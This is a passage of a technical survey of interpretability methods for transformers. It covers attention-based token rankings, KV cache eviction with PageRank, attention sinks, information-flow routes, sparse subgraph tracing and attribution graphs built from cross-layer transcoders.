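Erel and colleagues ran all their experiments on vision models, whose tokens are mostly image patches. In the experiment closest to a test of importance, they hid tokens from image classifiers in order of rank and measured accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as a fraction of the original accuracy, so a lower number means the ranking was better at finding important tokens. CLS is the classification token, and the last two columns are self-supervised models.

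| Tokens hidden first | Supervised ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Most attended by the center patch | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Most attended by CLS | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Highest average attention | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Highest TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank is best in every column, but outside DINOv2 it beats the next-best method by only 0.01. CLS consistently ranked at or near the top, and hiding it lowered accuracy so much that Erel and colleagues exempted it from the test, along with DINOv2's registers (extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch). They also hid tokens only in the first half of the layers.

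In a second test, a simple classifier learned to recognize ten kinds of object from the attention scores alone. Its accuracy with TokenRank was 77.5% for DINOv1, 93.3% for DINOv2 and 76.1% for CLIP, compared with 75.5%, 91.3% and 75.8% with average attention. CLS attention outperformed TokenRank for both DINO models, with 79.9% for DINOv1 and 95.1% for DINOv2.

The largest gain came from using a short walk instead of the stationary vector. Erel and colleagues used FLUX, an image generator, to outline the object in each of 4,276 pictures. The walk started at the word for the object and moved to the patches that attend to it. Two steps gave a mean average precision of 94.3, compared with 87.2 for one step and 90.5 for the best earlier method. A third step lowered it to 89.8, because the outgoing walk drifts toward the background. The earlier method was slightly better on the overlap between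 the predicted and true outlines (71.0 against 70.2).

They also used TokenRank in a technique that guides the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from blurred versions of important regions. This improved the FID score (lower is better) from 52.5 to 50.1, but the generator scored 45.8 without any guidance.

A high incoming TokenRank means that a token receives a lot of attention, either directly or through other tokens. Among ordinary image patches, incoming TokenRank is slightly better than a simple average at identifying which ones the classifier needs.

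### Deciding which tokens to keep in memory

Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, apply a similar walk to language models to help choose what to evict from the key-value cache. When a model generates text, each head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the newest token with a key vector from every earlier token. Key and value vectors don't change once computed, so the model stores them in the cache. The cache grows with every token and can take up a lot of memory, so eviction methods delete the entries the model will probably need least.

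Kim and Park score tokens with personalized PageRank, in which the random jumps go to chosen nodes. Their method, PRKV, has two versions with different graphs:

- The landmark version has nodes for the most recent 64 or 128 tokens and for one token from each earlier block of 64, picked because its key is unlike the average key. The edge weights are attention weights among these nodes, recomputed with a causal mask.
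- The co-attention version includes every cached token and links two tokens if the same recent queries attend to both. If $A_{qi}$ is the attention from recent query $q$ to token $i$, the edge weight is $S_{ij}=\sum_q A_{qi}A_{qj}$. Each row is then rescaled to sum to 1.

The restart vector $u$ favors recent tokens. In the landmark version, every node gets a share, and the most recent quarter get double. The co-attention version restarts only in the recent window, with double shares for the latest quarter. Kim and Park start from $r=u$ and replace $r$ with $0.85\,rQ+0.15\,u$ three times, where $Q$ holds the transition probabilities. They add a small constant to the result, then multiply the sum by the size of the token's value vector, because a large vector changes the output more for the same attention weight. The first four tokens stay in the cache whatever their scores.

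The table shows the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on LongBench, a set of 16 long-text tasks. The model scores 47.3 with the full cache. SnapKV ranks tokens by the attention they get from recent queries, and Expected Attention estimates the attention they will get from future queries.

| Method | 10% deleted | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 47.1 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 41.9 | 35.1 |
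| Expected Attention | 48.1 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| PageRank alone, landmark | 46.1 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 32.9 |
| PageRank alone, co-attention | 47.1 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 41.9 | 35.9 |
| Value size alone | 48.7 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 44.7 | 35.2 |
| PRKV, landmark | 47.7 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 37.6 |
| PRKV, co-attention | 47.5 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 39.1 |

PageRank alone does no better than SnapKV until 90% of the cache has been removed. A mathematical reason to expect this for the co-attention graph is that its edge weights $S_{ij}$ are symmetric. A random walk on a symmetric graph converges to scores proportional to each node's total edge weight. In this graph, that total is exactly the attention the token received from the recent queries, so without restarts the walk would converge to a plain attention score.

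Much of PRKV's advantage comes from value size. Ranking tokens by value size alone outperforms the full cache when half the tokens are removed. The landmark version depends especially heavily on value size because its graph has only about 220 nodes for an average LongBench prompt of about 10,000 tokens. The other 98% of tokens have a PageRank of zero, so value size alone determines their rank.

PageRank seems to help when memory is limited. With 90% of the cache deleted, combining it with value size raises the score from 35.2 to 39.1. But the ablations don't include recent attention multiplied by value size, so it's unclear whether the gain comes from the walk or whether any reasonable attention score would work as well. Kim and Park's diagnostic on Llama-3.1-8B doesn't settle this either. PageRank predicted later attention better than the attention from one position did, but it also used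 attention from the rest of the window.

The gap between the co-attention version and SnapKV is much larger on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval, tracing and counting tasks. On 4,000-token texts, Qwen3-8B scores 95.4 with the full cache. When half of the cache is deleted, it scores 55.2 with SnapKV and 86.6 with the co-attention version, about the same as with Expected Attention (86.7). When 90% is deleted, it scores 23.4 with SnapKV, 59.2 with the co-attention version and 58.9 with Expected Attention.

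For math problems, Kim and Park evicted tokens while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote its answers. The co-attention version solved 52.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 with a cache one-eighth of the maximum answer length, the same as with a full-length cache, while Expected Attention solved 46.0%. With the same reduction, the co-attention version solved 7 of the 30 problems in AIME25, while TOVA, a simpler method that drops low-attention tokens, solved 11.

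A high PRKV score is best understood as a forecast that deleting the token would make later predictions worse. The forecast can be useful even if the walk is nothing like how the model computes its answer.

### Attention sinks

Kim and Park's rule of always keeping the first four tokens reflects a known failure of caches that hold only recent tokens: prediction errors jump as soon as the first few tokens drop out. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that keeping four of them fixes the problem. These tokens usually carry very little meaning, but they matter because they are attention sinks.

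Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start-of-text token on a typical prompt. The share of heads that give this token more than 80% of their attention on average rises from 46% in the 8B model to 78% in the 405B model.

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still attend to something, and attending to the sink does little harm. Barbero and colleagues show this with a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, which has the smallest value vector. Changing the softmax also supports this explanation. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a variant that lets the weights sum to less than 1, which cut first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%.

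*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector is 3 to 10 times smaller than a typical one. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink whose value vector has size 0.1, and 0.2 to a word whose value vector has size 1. The sink adds a vector of size 0.08 and the word adds one of size 0.2. Setting the sink's value vector to zero changes the output little. But removing the sink from the softmax does damage because its attention moves to the word. The word's weight rises from 0.2 to 1, and its contribution becomes five times as large.

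Barbero and colleagues measured this damage in small models they trained. When the start token had always come first in training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, roughly the change from guessing among 15 equally likely tokens to guessing among 1,900. When training hadn't always put it first, removing it made almost no difference (2.69 against 2.70), because whatever token came first became the sink. They argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes all the tokens' vectors too similar. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more when the start token was missing.

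Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that sink values point away from those of other tokens and so partly cancel them, which suggests that the sink is not passive. They measure a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the relative size of its value vector, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the layer's output. To compare this measure with three other scores, including raw attention, they set the values of high-scoring tokens to zero in four language models, leaving the sinks alone. Their measure was the best at finding tokens that mattered, and raw attention was the worst.

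Some sinks do carry content. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds in vision transformers. One kind has a tiny value vector. Zeroing that vector has little effect, but blocking attention to the sink is disruptive. The other kind has a value vector of normal size and sends the same update to many tokens, so removing its contribution matters. Both kinds look alike in attention maps, so a ranking based only on attention can't distinguish them.

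A sink's high TokenRank can therefore mean that many heads are idle or that many tokens are receiving the same information. The PRKV score has the opposite problem. It multiplies by value size, so a sink with a tiny value vector ranks lower even though deleting it could be disastrous. Kim and Park avoid this by giving the first four tokens an infinite score, and Erel and colleagues avoid it by never hiding CLS or the registers, which often act as sinks in vision models. As a result, neither set of experiments tests the ranking on the tokens where attention and content differ most.

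## Extracting the main routes to a single prediction

Information Flow Routes, the 2024 method by Ferrando and Voita, weights each edge according to the vector it carries, unlike rankings based only on attention weights. It starts from the last token's final vector and works backward through the model, keeping only the edges that contribute most, which leaves a small subgraph for one prediction.

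### How the search works

Ferrando and Voita start from their graph of the full forward pass and split the output of each attention head by source token. At position $i$, head $h$ adds a separate vector $\alpha^h_{ij}f^h(x_j)$ for every position $j$ it reads from. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so the tenth token's post-attention node is the sum of 120 vectors from the heads and one from the residual stream. To make this split, they treat the attention weights and the layer normalization scale as constants.

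Every node is now a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$. The importance of an edge depends on how close its vector is to that sum:

$$p_j=\max\big(\|y\|_1-\|y-z_j\|_1,\;0\big),\qquad \text{importance}_j=\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Take $z_1=(3,0)$ and $z_2=(1,1)$. Their sum, $(4,1)$, has size 5. $z_1$ is at distance 2 from the sum and $z_2$ is at distance 3, so their proximities are 3 and 2, and their importances are 0.6 and 0.4.

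When vectors cancel, the measure can give large vectors a score of zero. For example, $(5,0)$, $(-4,0)$ and $(0,1)$ add up to $(1,1)$. The first two are farther from the sum than the zero vector is, so both score zero.

| Vector | Importance by proximity | Share of total size | Change in the sum if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| (−4, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

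The third vector gets all the importance, although removing either of the others would change the sum much more. This is partly reasonable, because removing the first two together would change the sum by only 1. But a researcher who reads the scores as the effects of removing single edges would wrongly expect removing the third vector to change the sum the most.

Starting from the final node, the search keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then repeats this at the nodes those edges come from. With $\tau=0.04$, at most 24 edges into a node can pass, because their importances add up to 1. If 30 vectors contribute equally, none pass. The threshold applies to each edge separately, so an edge that supplies 5% of a node stays in the graph even if that node supplies only 5% of the next one, whereas rollout would multiply the two shares. MLP edges pass more easily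 than attention edges because each one carries the output of a whole MLP block. Ferrando and Voita suggest separate thresholds for the two types but didn't try them.

### Comparison with patching on GPT-2 Small

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with two circuits that other researchers had found by patching. A circuit is a subgraph thought to carry out a particular behavior. The first, from Wang and colleagues, is for indirect object identification. In the earlier example, this means naming Mary as the person John gave a drink to. The circuit includes duplicate token heads, which respond to the repeated name, and name mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

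A head counted as active on a prompt if the routes included at least one of its edges. The heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit were among the most frequently active, but several generic heads outside the circuit were also active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then measured how much each head's activation frequency differed between these prompts and contrasting prompts with three different names. This comparison filtered out the generic heads. It also filtered out heads that read from the previous token, which were equally important when no name was repeated.

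This is good evidence that the routes contain the heads found by patching. However, Ferrando and Voita compared the two only with plots of head frequencies, without an overlap score, and didn't test whether the routes alone would produce "Mary".

The second circuit, from Hanna and colleagues, handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues used a contrasting prompt whose start year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that all the heads important for the original task were still important with that template, but the "greater-than" heads became less important when they changed the ending to 00. They attribute this to 01 still requiring a comparison, since 00 would be wrong. But if the end year has to be later than the start year, 01 rules out two endings and 00 rules out one, which is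 a very small difference. The model may also treat round years differently for some other reason.

Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the template. Their experiment doesn't show this directly, because they compared how often heads were active and didn't repeat the patching. A head could be active equally often on both prompts but write different information. For example, it might favor endings above 32 after 1732 and endings above 01 after 1701. Patching its output from one run into the other could then change the answer.

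Extracting the routes is fast because it needs only one forward pass. It took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 indirect-object prompts, while ACDC, an automated method by Conmy and colleagues that uses patching to search for circuits, took 8 minutes on one GPU. The gap is about a hundredfold, though the ACDC time comes from their report, so the hardware may have differed.

### The choice of contrast

Patching requires someone to write a contrasting prompt for each task, which Ferrando and Voita consider a flaw. It restricts researchers to tidy templates, and two people can reasonably choose different contrasts and find different circuits. They also mention self-repair, in which later components compensate for a disabled one, making its measured effect too small. Information Flow Routes avoids this problem because it makes no interventions.

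The other view is that the contrast defines the question. "Which heads matter for predicting Mary?" could mean the heads that produce any name or the heads that choose Mary over John. Comparing against a prompt with three different names isolates the information that depends on the repetition. Comparing against a different prompt isolates something else, so the two comparisons can yield different circuits without contradicting each other. Ferrando and Voita needed the same contrasting prompts to separate the task-specific heads from the generic ones, which suggests that their method still requires choosing a contrast, but at a later stage.

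The second view seems right about what patching measures, but researchers may not know exactly what their template tests. Changing 01 to 00 alters the arithmetic slightly and may alter other things too. Ordinary text often has no obvious contrast, so a method that works without one is useful for finding components worth testing.

### Heads in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita used this freedom to study Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. They found two kinds of head that were generally important. A previous-token head gets more than half of its influence from the preceding token in at least 70% of cases. Almost all such heads were by far the most important in their layers. Subword-merging heads, which are in the lower layers, combine the pieces of a word split into several tokens. They draw mainly on earlier pieces of the same word and contribute almost nothing when a token starts a new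 word.

The importances also revealed an attention sink. The first period in a text received almost no contribution from attention or MLP blocks except in the first and last few layers, and its vector passed through the residual stream nearly unchanged. For later tokens, it functioned like the start-of-text token. This happened even when the period belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

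Other heads were specialized by domain. The heads most important for addition were among the least important for web text, and a few heads were active for addition but not subtraction, or the reverse. Different heads were important for code and for languages other than English, but Ferrando and Voita found none specific to a single foreign language. To see which tokens the specialized heads promote, they decomposed some of the heads' weight matrices and converted the main directions into vocabulary tokens. One head used for code promoted words such as "iOS" and "Xcode". This independent check supports the idea that the heads are specialized, but Ferrando and Voita didn't remove the addition heads, so it isn't known whether the model needs them to add.

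### A graph of individual neurons

An earlier method, *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023), shows routes in more detail. It turns one forward pass of GPT-2 into an interactive graph whose nodes are individual neurons, small groups of neurons, or intermediate vectors. The edges have scores such as attention weights and neuron activations, and the graph shows only the highest-scoring edges at each step. *VISIT* labels nodes using the logit lens, which applies the model's final layer normalization and output matrix to an intermediate vector and reads off the most likely token.

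They tried this on the Mary and John sentence. In layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one head ranked "Mary" last, which matches a head that Wang and colleagues had found to work against the correct name. The attention block's output decoded to "John", with "Mary" second at about 2%. After the model added this output to the residual stream, the probability of "Mary" was almost 93%, so a node's label can differ sharply from the prediction it contributes to.

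Katz and Belinkov also found that each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium had at least one MLP neuron that ranked among the 100 most active, out of 4,096, on more than 85% of prompts. These neurons had unusually large vectors, but the vectors decoded to a fairly even spread over the vocabulary. Katz and Belinkov call them regularization neurons and suggest that they add something like a constant to the residual stream. A graph that keeps the most active neurons will therefore usually include some that reveal little about the particular prompt. Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that they ran no causal tests and that neurons missing from the graph may also matter.

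### How many edges a prediction needs

One way to test a subgraph is to set every edge outside it to zero and see whether the model still makes the same prediction. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 language models. They adapted Ferrando and Voita's backward search but measured an edge's importance by the size of its vector, because they found that the original proximity score correlated poorly with how well the subgraph reproduced the output. The error fell roughly linearly as the subgraph grew. In OLMo2-7B, a subgraph with 30% of the edges recovered the most likely token but no more than the top 20% of the probability mass. They concluded that computation in language models is generally dense.

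In May, the same researchers came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), using a new method called s-Trace. The January search applied a single threshold to raw vector sizes throughout the model. But a vector of size 1 is most of the input to a node whose incoming vectors have a total size of 1.5, and almost nothing if the total is 200. s-Trace divides the size of an edge's vector $v_e$ by the total for all the edges into the same node:

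$$I(e)=\frac{\|v_e\|_1}{\sum_{e'}\|v_{e'}\|_1}.$$

The search can also use a budget of $s$ edges instead of a threshold. It starts at the last token's final node and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into any node already in the subgraph, until it reaches the budget. In the small example with cancellation, it would add the first vector first, with a score of 0.5.

Kervadec and colleagues tested s-Trace on ten models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages that averaged 40 words. They measured error by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities that the full model and the subgraph give each token, then halving the sum. If the full model gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 and the subgraph gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the error is 0.2.

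About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability mass. After that, the error fell slowly, and recovering more of the distribution took roughly ten times as many edges. The method outperformed a random search that favored residual and MLP edges.

The January conclusion was therefore probably due more to the search method than to the models. Any such search gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient subgraph, so failing to find a small one doesn't prove that none exists. The May figures are also upper limits, and a better search might lower them.

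A subgraph with 0.1% of the edges can contain much more than 0.1% of the computation. Over 99% of the edges in the full graph are attention edges, but a subgraph of this size has about 50% attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% MLP edges. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the graph for a 50-token prompt has about 1.3 million edges, so 0.1% is about 1,300 edges. If 260 of these are MLP edges, each containing thousands of neurons, the subgraph includes about one-sixth of the 1,600 times that the model runs an MLP block on a token.

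Much of this small subgraph is also generic. In Qwen3-14B-Base, the most common 20% of components accounted for 80% of the edges across all passages. Subgraphs for two random passages shared about half of their combined components. Most of the edges were in the early and early-middle layers. As with the generic heads in GPT-2, a component can be part of a sufficient subgraph without being specific to the prompt.

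Uncertain predictions tended to need more edges, though the average correlation with uncertainty was only 0.22. Frequent words tended to need fewer, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.22 depending on the model.

Kervadec and colleagues also compared scoring methods and found that vector size consistently did better than closeness or direction. Their proximity score differed slightly from Ferrando and Voita's because it shifted negative values upward instead of setting them to zero. This shift can give even a vector of zeros a positive score, which may have put proximity at a disadvantage.

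To check whether the chosen edges were necessary as well as sufficient, Kervadec and colleagues removed only those edges, leaving the residual connections in place. Removing fewer than 0.01% of the edges did little damage, but the error rose quickly once they removed more. They did not use patching because general text has no standard contrasting prompt and because patching millions of edges would take far too long. Their own test still took 32 hours for 100 passages on a 13-billion-parameter model, while finding the subgraphs took 3. Setting edges to zero can push the model into states it never encounters in normal use, so some of the error may come from the test itself.

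### Explaining errors on benchmarks

A contrast doesn't have to be a second prompt. It can be a second answer to the same prompt. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, took a wrong token that a model had produced and a correct alternative, and asked why the model preferred the wrong one. The quantity they explain is the difference between the two logits:

$$\Delta\ell=\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\ell_{\text{correct}}.$$

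Tan and colleagues trace this difference back through the model with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a number among the values that produced it. In practice, they multiply each residual-stream vector by a modified gradient of $\Delta\ell$, which gives every token at every layer a signed score. A positive score indicates support for the wrong token, and a negative score indicates support for the correct one. Rollout, attention flow and the proximity measure cannot make this distinction. Further backward passes give the edge weights, the amounts of relevance that pass from one node to another. For each pair of layers, they keep the largest edges that together carry 85% of the total absolute relevance.

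They collected 926 errors on four benchmarks covering instruction following, agent tasks, math and coding, but could use only about a fifth of them. For an error to qualify, they had to find the first wrong token and a replacement that put the model back on a correct path, and the logit difference had to be greater than 1. Most of the instruction-following and agent errors did not qualify because no suitable replacement existed. The results therefore apply to errors that depend on a single token, and many errors in practice may not.

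In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, so it didn't count against the comma. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word clearly counted against it. Giving too little weight to a relevant token was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

For most of the usable errors outside math, the researchers could identify a pattern from the input token scores alone. The graph helped with some of the others. In one, the model should have started its answer with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First" instead. The prompt strongly supported both options. The graph showed the brackets ahead at layer 16, but "First" gained more in the later layers and ended with a logit lead of 5.25.

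The graph did not explain a substantial share of the math errors. For example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4, then predicted 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The scores showed which tokens influenced the prediction but not how the calculation went wrong.

Whether a graph "explains" an error is also a matter of judgment. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the math cases and 47% of the coding cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of another set of coding cases.

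Tan and colleagues tested the token scores on 60 errors by masking the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time and took an average of 1.7 tokens. With a simple gradient score, it took 3.7 tokens and worked 96.7% of the time. The test supports the token ranking, but a model can stop preferring the wrong token without giving the right answer. Tan and colleagues also didn't compare the results with masking random tokens or test the graph's internal edges.

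The choice of correct token made a moderate difference. For 12 errors, Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible replacements, and on average 7.5 of the top ten tokens stayed the same.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the instruction-following errors. The scores became more negative in larger models, which they take as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of this result follows from the method, because the scores divide up the logit difference. If a larger model prefers the correct token, the total should become more negative whatever the reason. The tokens stating the instruction also changed from slightly supporting the error to opposing it, which is more informative.

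Each node in these graphs represents a whole residual-stream vector, whose entries are summed into one score. Tan and colleagues think explaining the arithmetic errors will require tracing individual neurons.

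## Summing influence over all paths in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use nodes much smaller than whole residual-stream vectors. They replace a model's MLP neurons with learned features, draw an attribution graph of the features behind one prediction, and score each feature by adding up its influence along every path to the output.

### Replacing neurons with features

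Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, which is a drawback of using them as nodes. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes an early attempt to undo this, which split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

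These features are the units of a second network, trained so that only a few are active at a time. One such network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to reproduce a vector from the model. Another is a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Transcoders are better suited to drawing graphs because their features replace the MLP's computation, whereas the MLP's neurons still lie between one SAE feature and the next.

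Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If $x^l$ is the residual stream that layer $l$'s features read, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

$$a^l=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^l_{\text{enc}}x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'\le l}W^{l'\to l}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{l'}.$$

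JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training penalizes both prediction errors and having many active features.

The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Training CLTs takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and one with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

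They also ran the 18-layer model with the CLT's predictions in place of all its MLP outputs. This replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, the replacement model is too inaccurate to explain the original model's predictions reliably.

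### Why the edges are linear

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add a constant to each CLT prediction so that it matches the real MLP output. They also fix the attention weights and the layer normalization scale at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same logits as the original model.

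The attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the output logits and the CLT's errors. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot explain where the errors come from.

With the attention weights and scales fixed, the only operations between one feature and the next are additions and multiplications by constants. The weight of the edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

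$$E_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount that each unit of activation adds to the input of $t$. The factor $w_{s\to t}$ covers every route through attention heads and residual connections that doesn't pass through another feature. If $s$ has an activation of 3 and $w_{s\to t}$ is 0.5, the edge weight is 1.5. A feature's total input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

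However, the threshold is still nonlinear, so removing a source can change a feature's activation by more than the edge weight. If a feature has a threshold of 1.5 and two incoming edges of weight 1, removing either source lowers its activation from 2 to 0.

### Calculating influence

A feature can affect the output both directly and through other features. To count both kinds of effect, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide the weights entering each node by their total. Let $A$ be the resulting matrix, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$.

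The entries of $A$ cover paths with one edge. The entries of $A^2$ add up all paths with two edges, each weighted by the product of its shares, and so on. The sum over all paths is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots$$

The graph has no cycles, so paths have a maximum length and the series ends. Multiplying $I+B$ by $I-A$ cancels every term except $I$, which gives a way to compute $B$ without listing the paths:

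$$B=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

A node's influence is its entry in the output logit's row of $B$. When the graph has several output logits, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the logits' probabilities.

For example, suppose feature F1 gets all its input from token T1, and feature F2 gets half from F1 and half from token T2. The output Y gets 0.2 of its input from F1 and 0.8 from F2.

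| Node | One-edge paths to Y | Two-edge paths | Three-edge paths | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| F1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| T1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| T2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

F1's direct weight of 0.2 understates its influence because F1 also supplies half of F2's input. T1 has no direct edge to Y, but it has the same influence as F1 because it is F1's only source.

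As with rollout, we can also interpret the score as a random walk. The walk starts at Y and moves backward, taking each edge with probability equal to its share. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. In this example every walk ends at a token, so the influences of T1 and T2 add up to 1. In a real attribution graph, some walks end at error nodes.

Katz centrality, a measure from the 1950s, also adds up paths of every length, but it multiplies each edge by a discount factor $\alpha$. In matrix form, the sum is $(I-\alpha A)^{-1}-I$. Graphs with cycles contain infinitely many paths, so the sum could grow without limit if there were no discount. The influence score uses the same sum with $\alpha=1$ and counts only the paths that end at the output. The score is also closely related to PageRank with the edges reversed, except that the walk always starts at the output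 and never makes random jumps.

### What absolute values hide

Suppose the edge from F2 to Y is negative and the other edges are positive. F1's direct path then contributes $+0.2$, while its path through F2 contributes $-0.5\times0.8=-0.4$. F1's net contribution to Y is $-0.2$, but its influence is still 0.6. If F1 supplied a quarter of F2's input, the two paths would cancel, but F1's influence would still be 0.4.

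Dividing by the total absolute edge weight also hides cancellation. A feature with incoming edges of $+10$ and $-9$ has an input of 1, while one with edges of $+10$ and $+9$ has an input of 19. In both cases, the two sources get shares of 0.53 and 0.47.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values, but this would leave out inhibition. In their graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". With absolute values, both effects count toward the features' influence, so a high score shows that a node has strong connections to the output but not whether it supports or opposes the prediction.

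### Pruning the graph

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep enough of the top ones to account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it enters, and keep enough of the top edges to account for about 98% of the total score. In the example, the edge from F1 to F2 scores $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, twice as much as the edge from F1 to Y.

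Pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The table shows how different node thresholds affect the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group". Completeness measures how much of the nodes' input the graph accounts for.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
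| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes edges whose own weights are below a cutoff, which is simpler but can keep a strong edge into a feature that barely affects the output. Libraries such as *circuit-tracer* and *CLT-Forge* (2026) can compute attribution graphs.

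### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a prediction the graph explains. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence. Pruned nodes count as error nodes.

If T2 in the example were an error node, 40% of the walks from Y would end there, so the replacement score would be 0.6. F2 would get half its input from the error, but F1 and Y would get none, so completeness, a weighted average over these three nodes, would be 0.83. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for nodes like F2, while the replacement score counts only complete paths back to a token.

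For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the unpruned CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that 39% of the influence traced back to errors, and a completeness score of 0.80. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored lower on both, at 0.37 and 0.78.

Cross-layer features also shorten the paths. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT combined them into features in the first layer. The result is easier to understand, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT graph would hide the process if the model really builds up this information step by step.

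### Testing the graphs by intervention

The local replacement model matches the original on the unchanged prompt because the errors are added back in, so the match does not show whether both compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing feature activations and measuring the effects on the original model.

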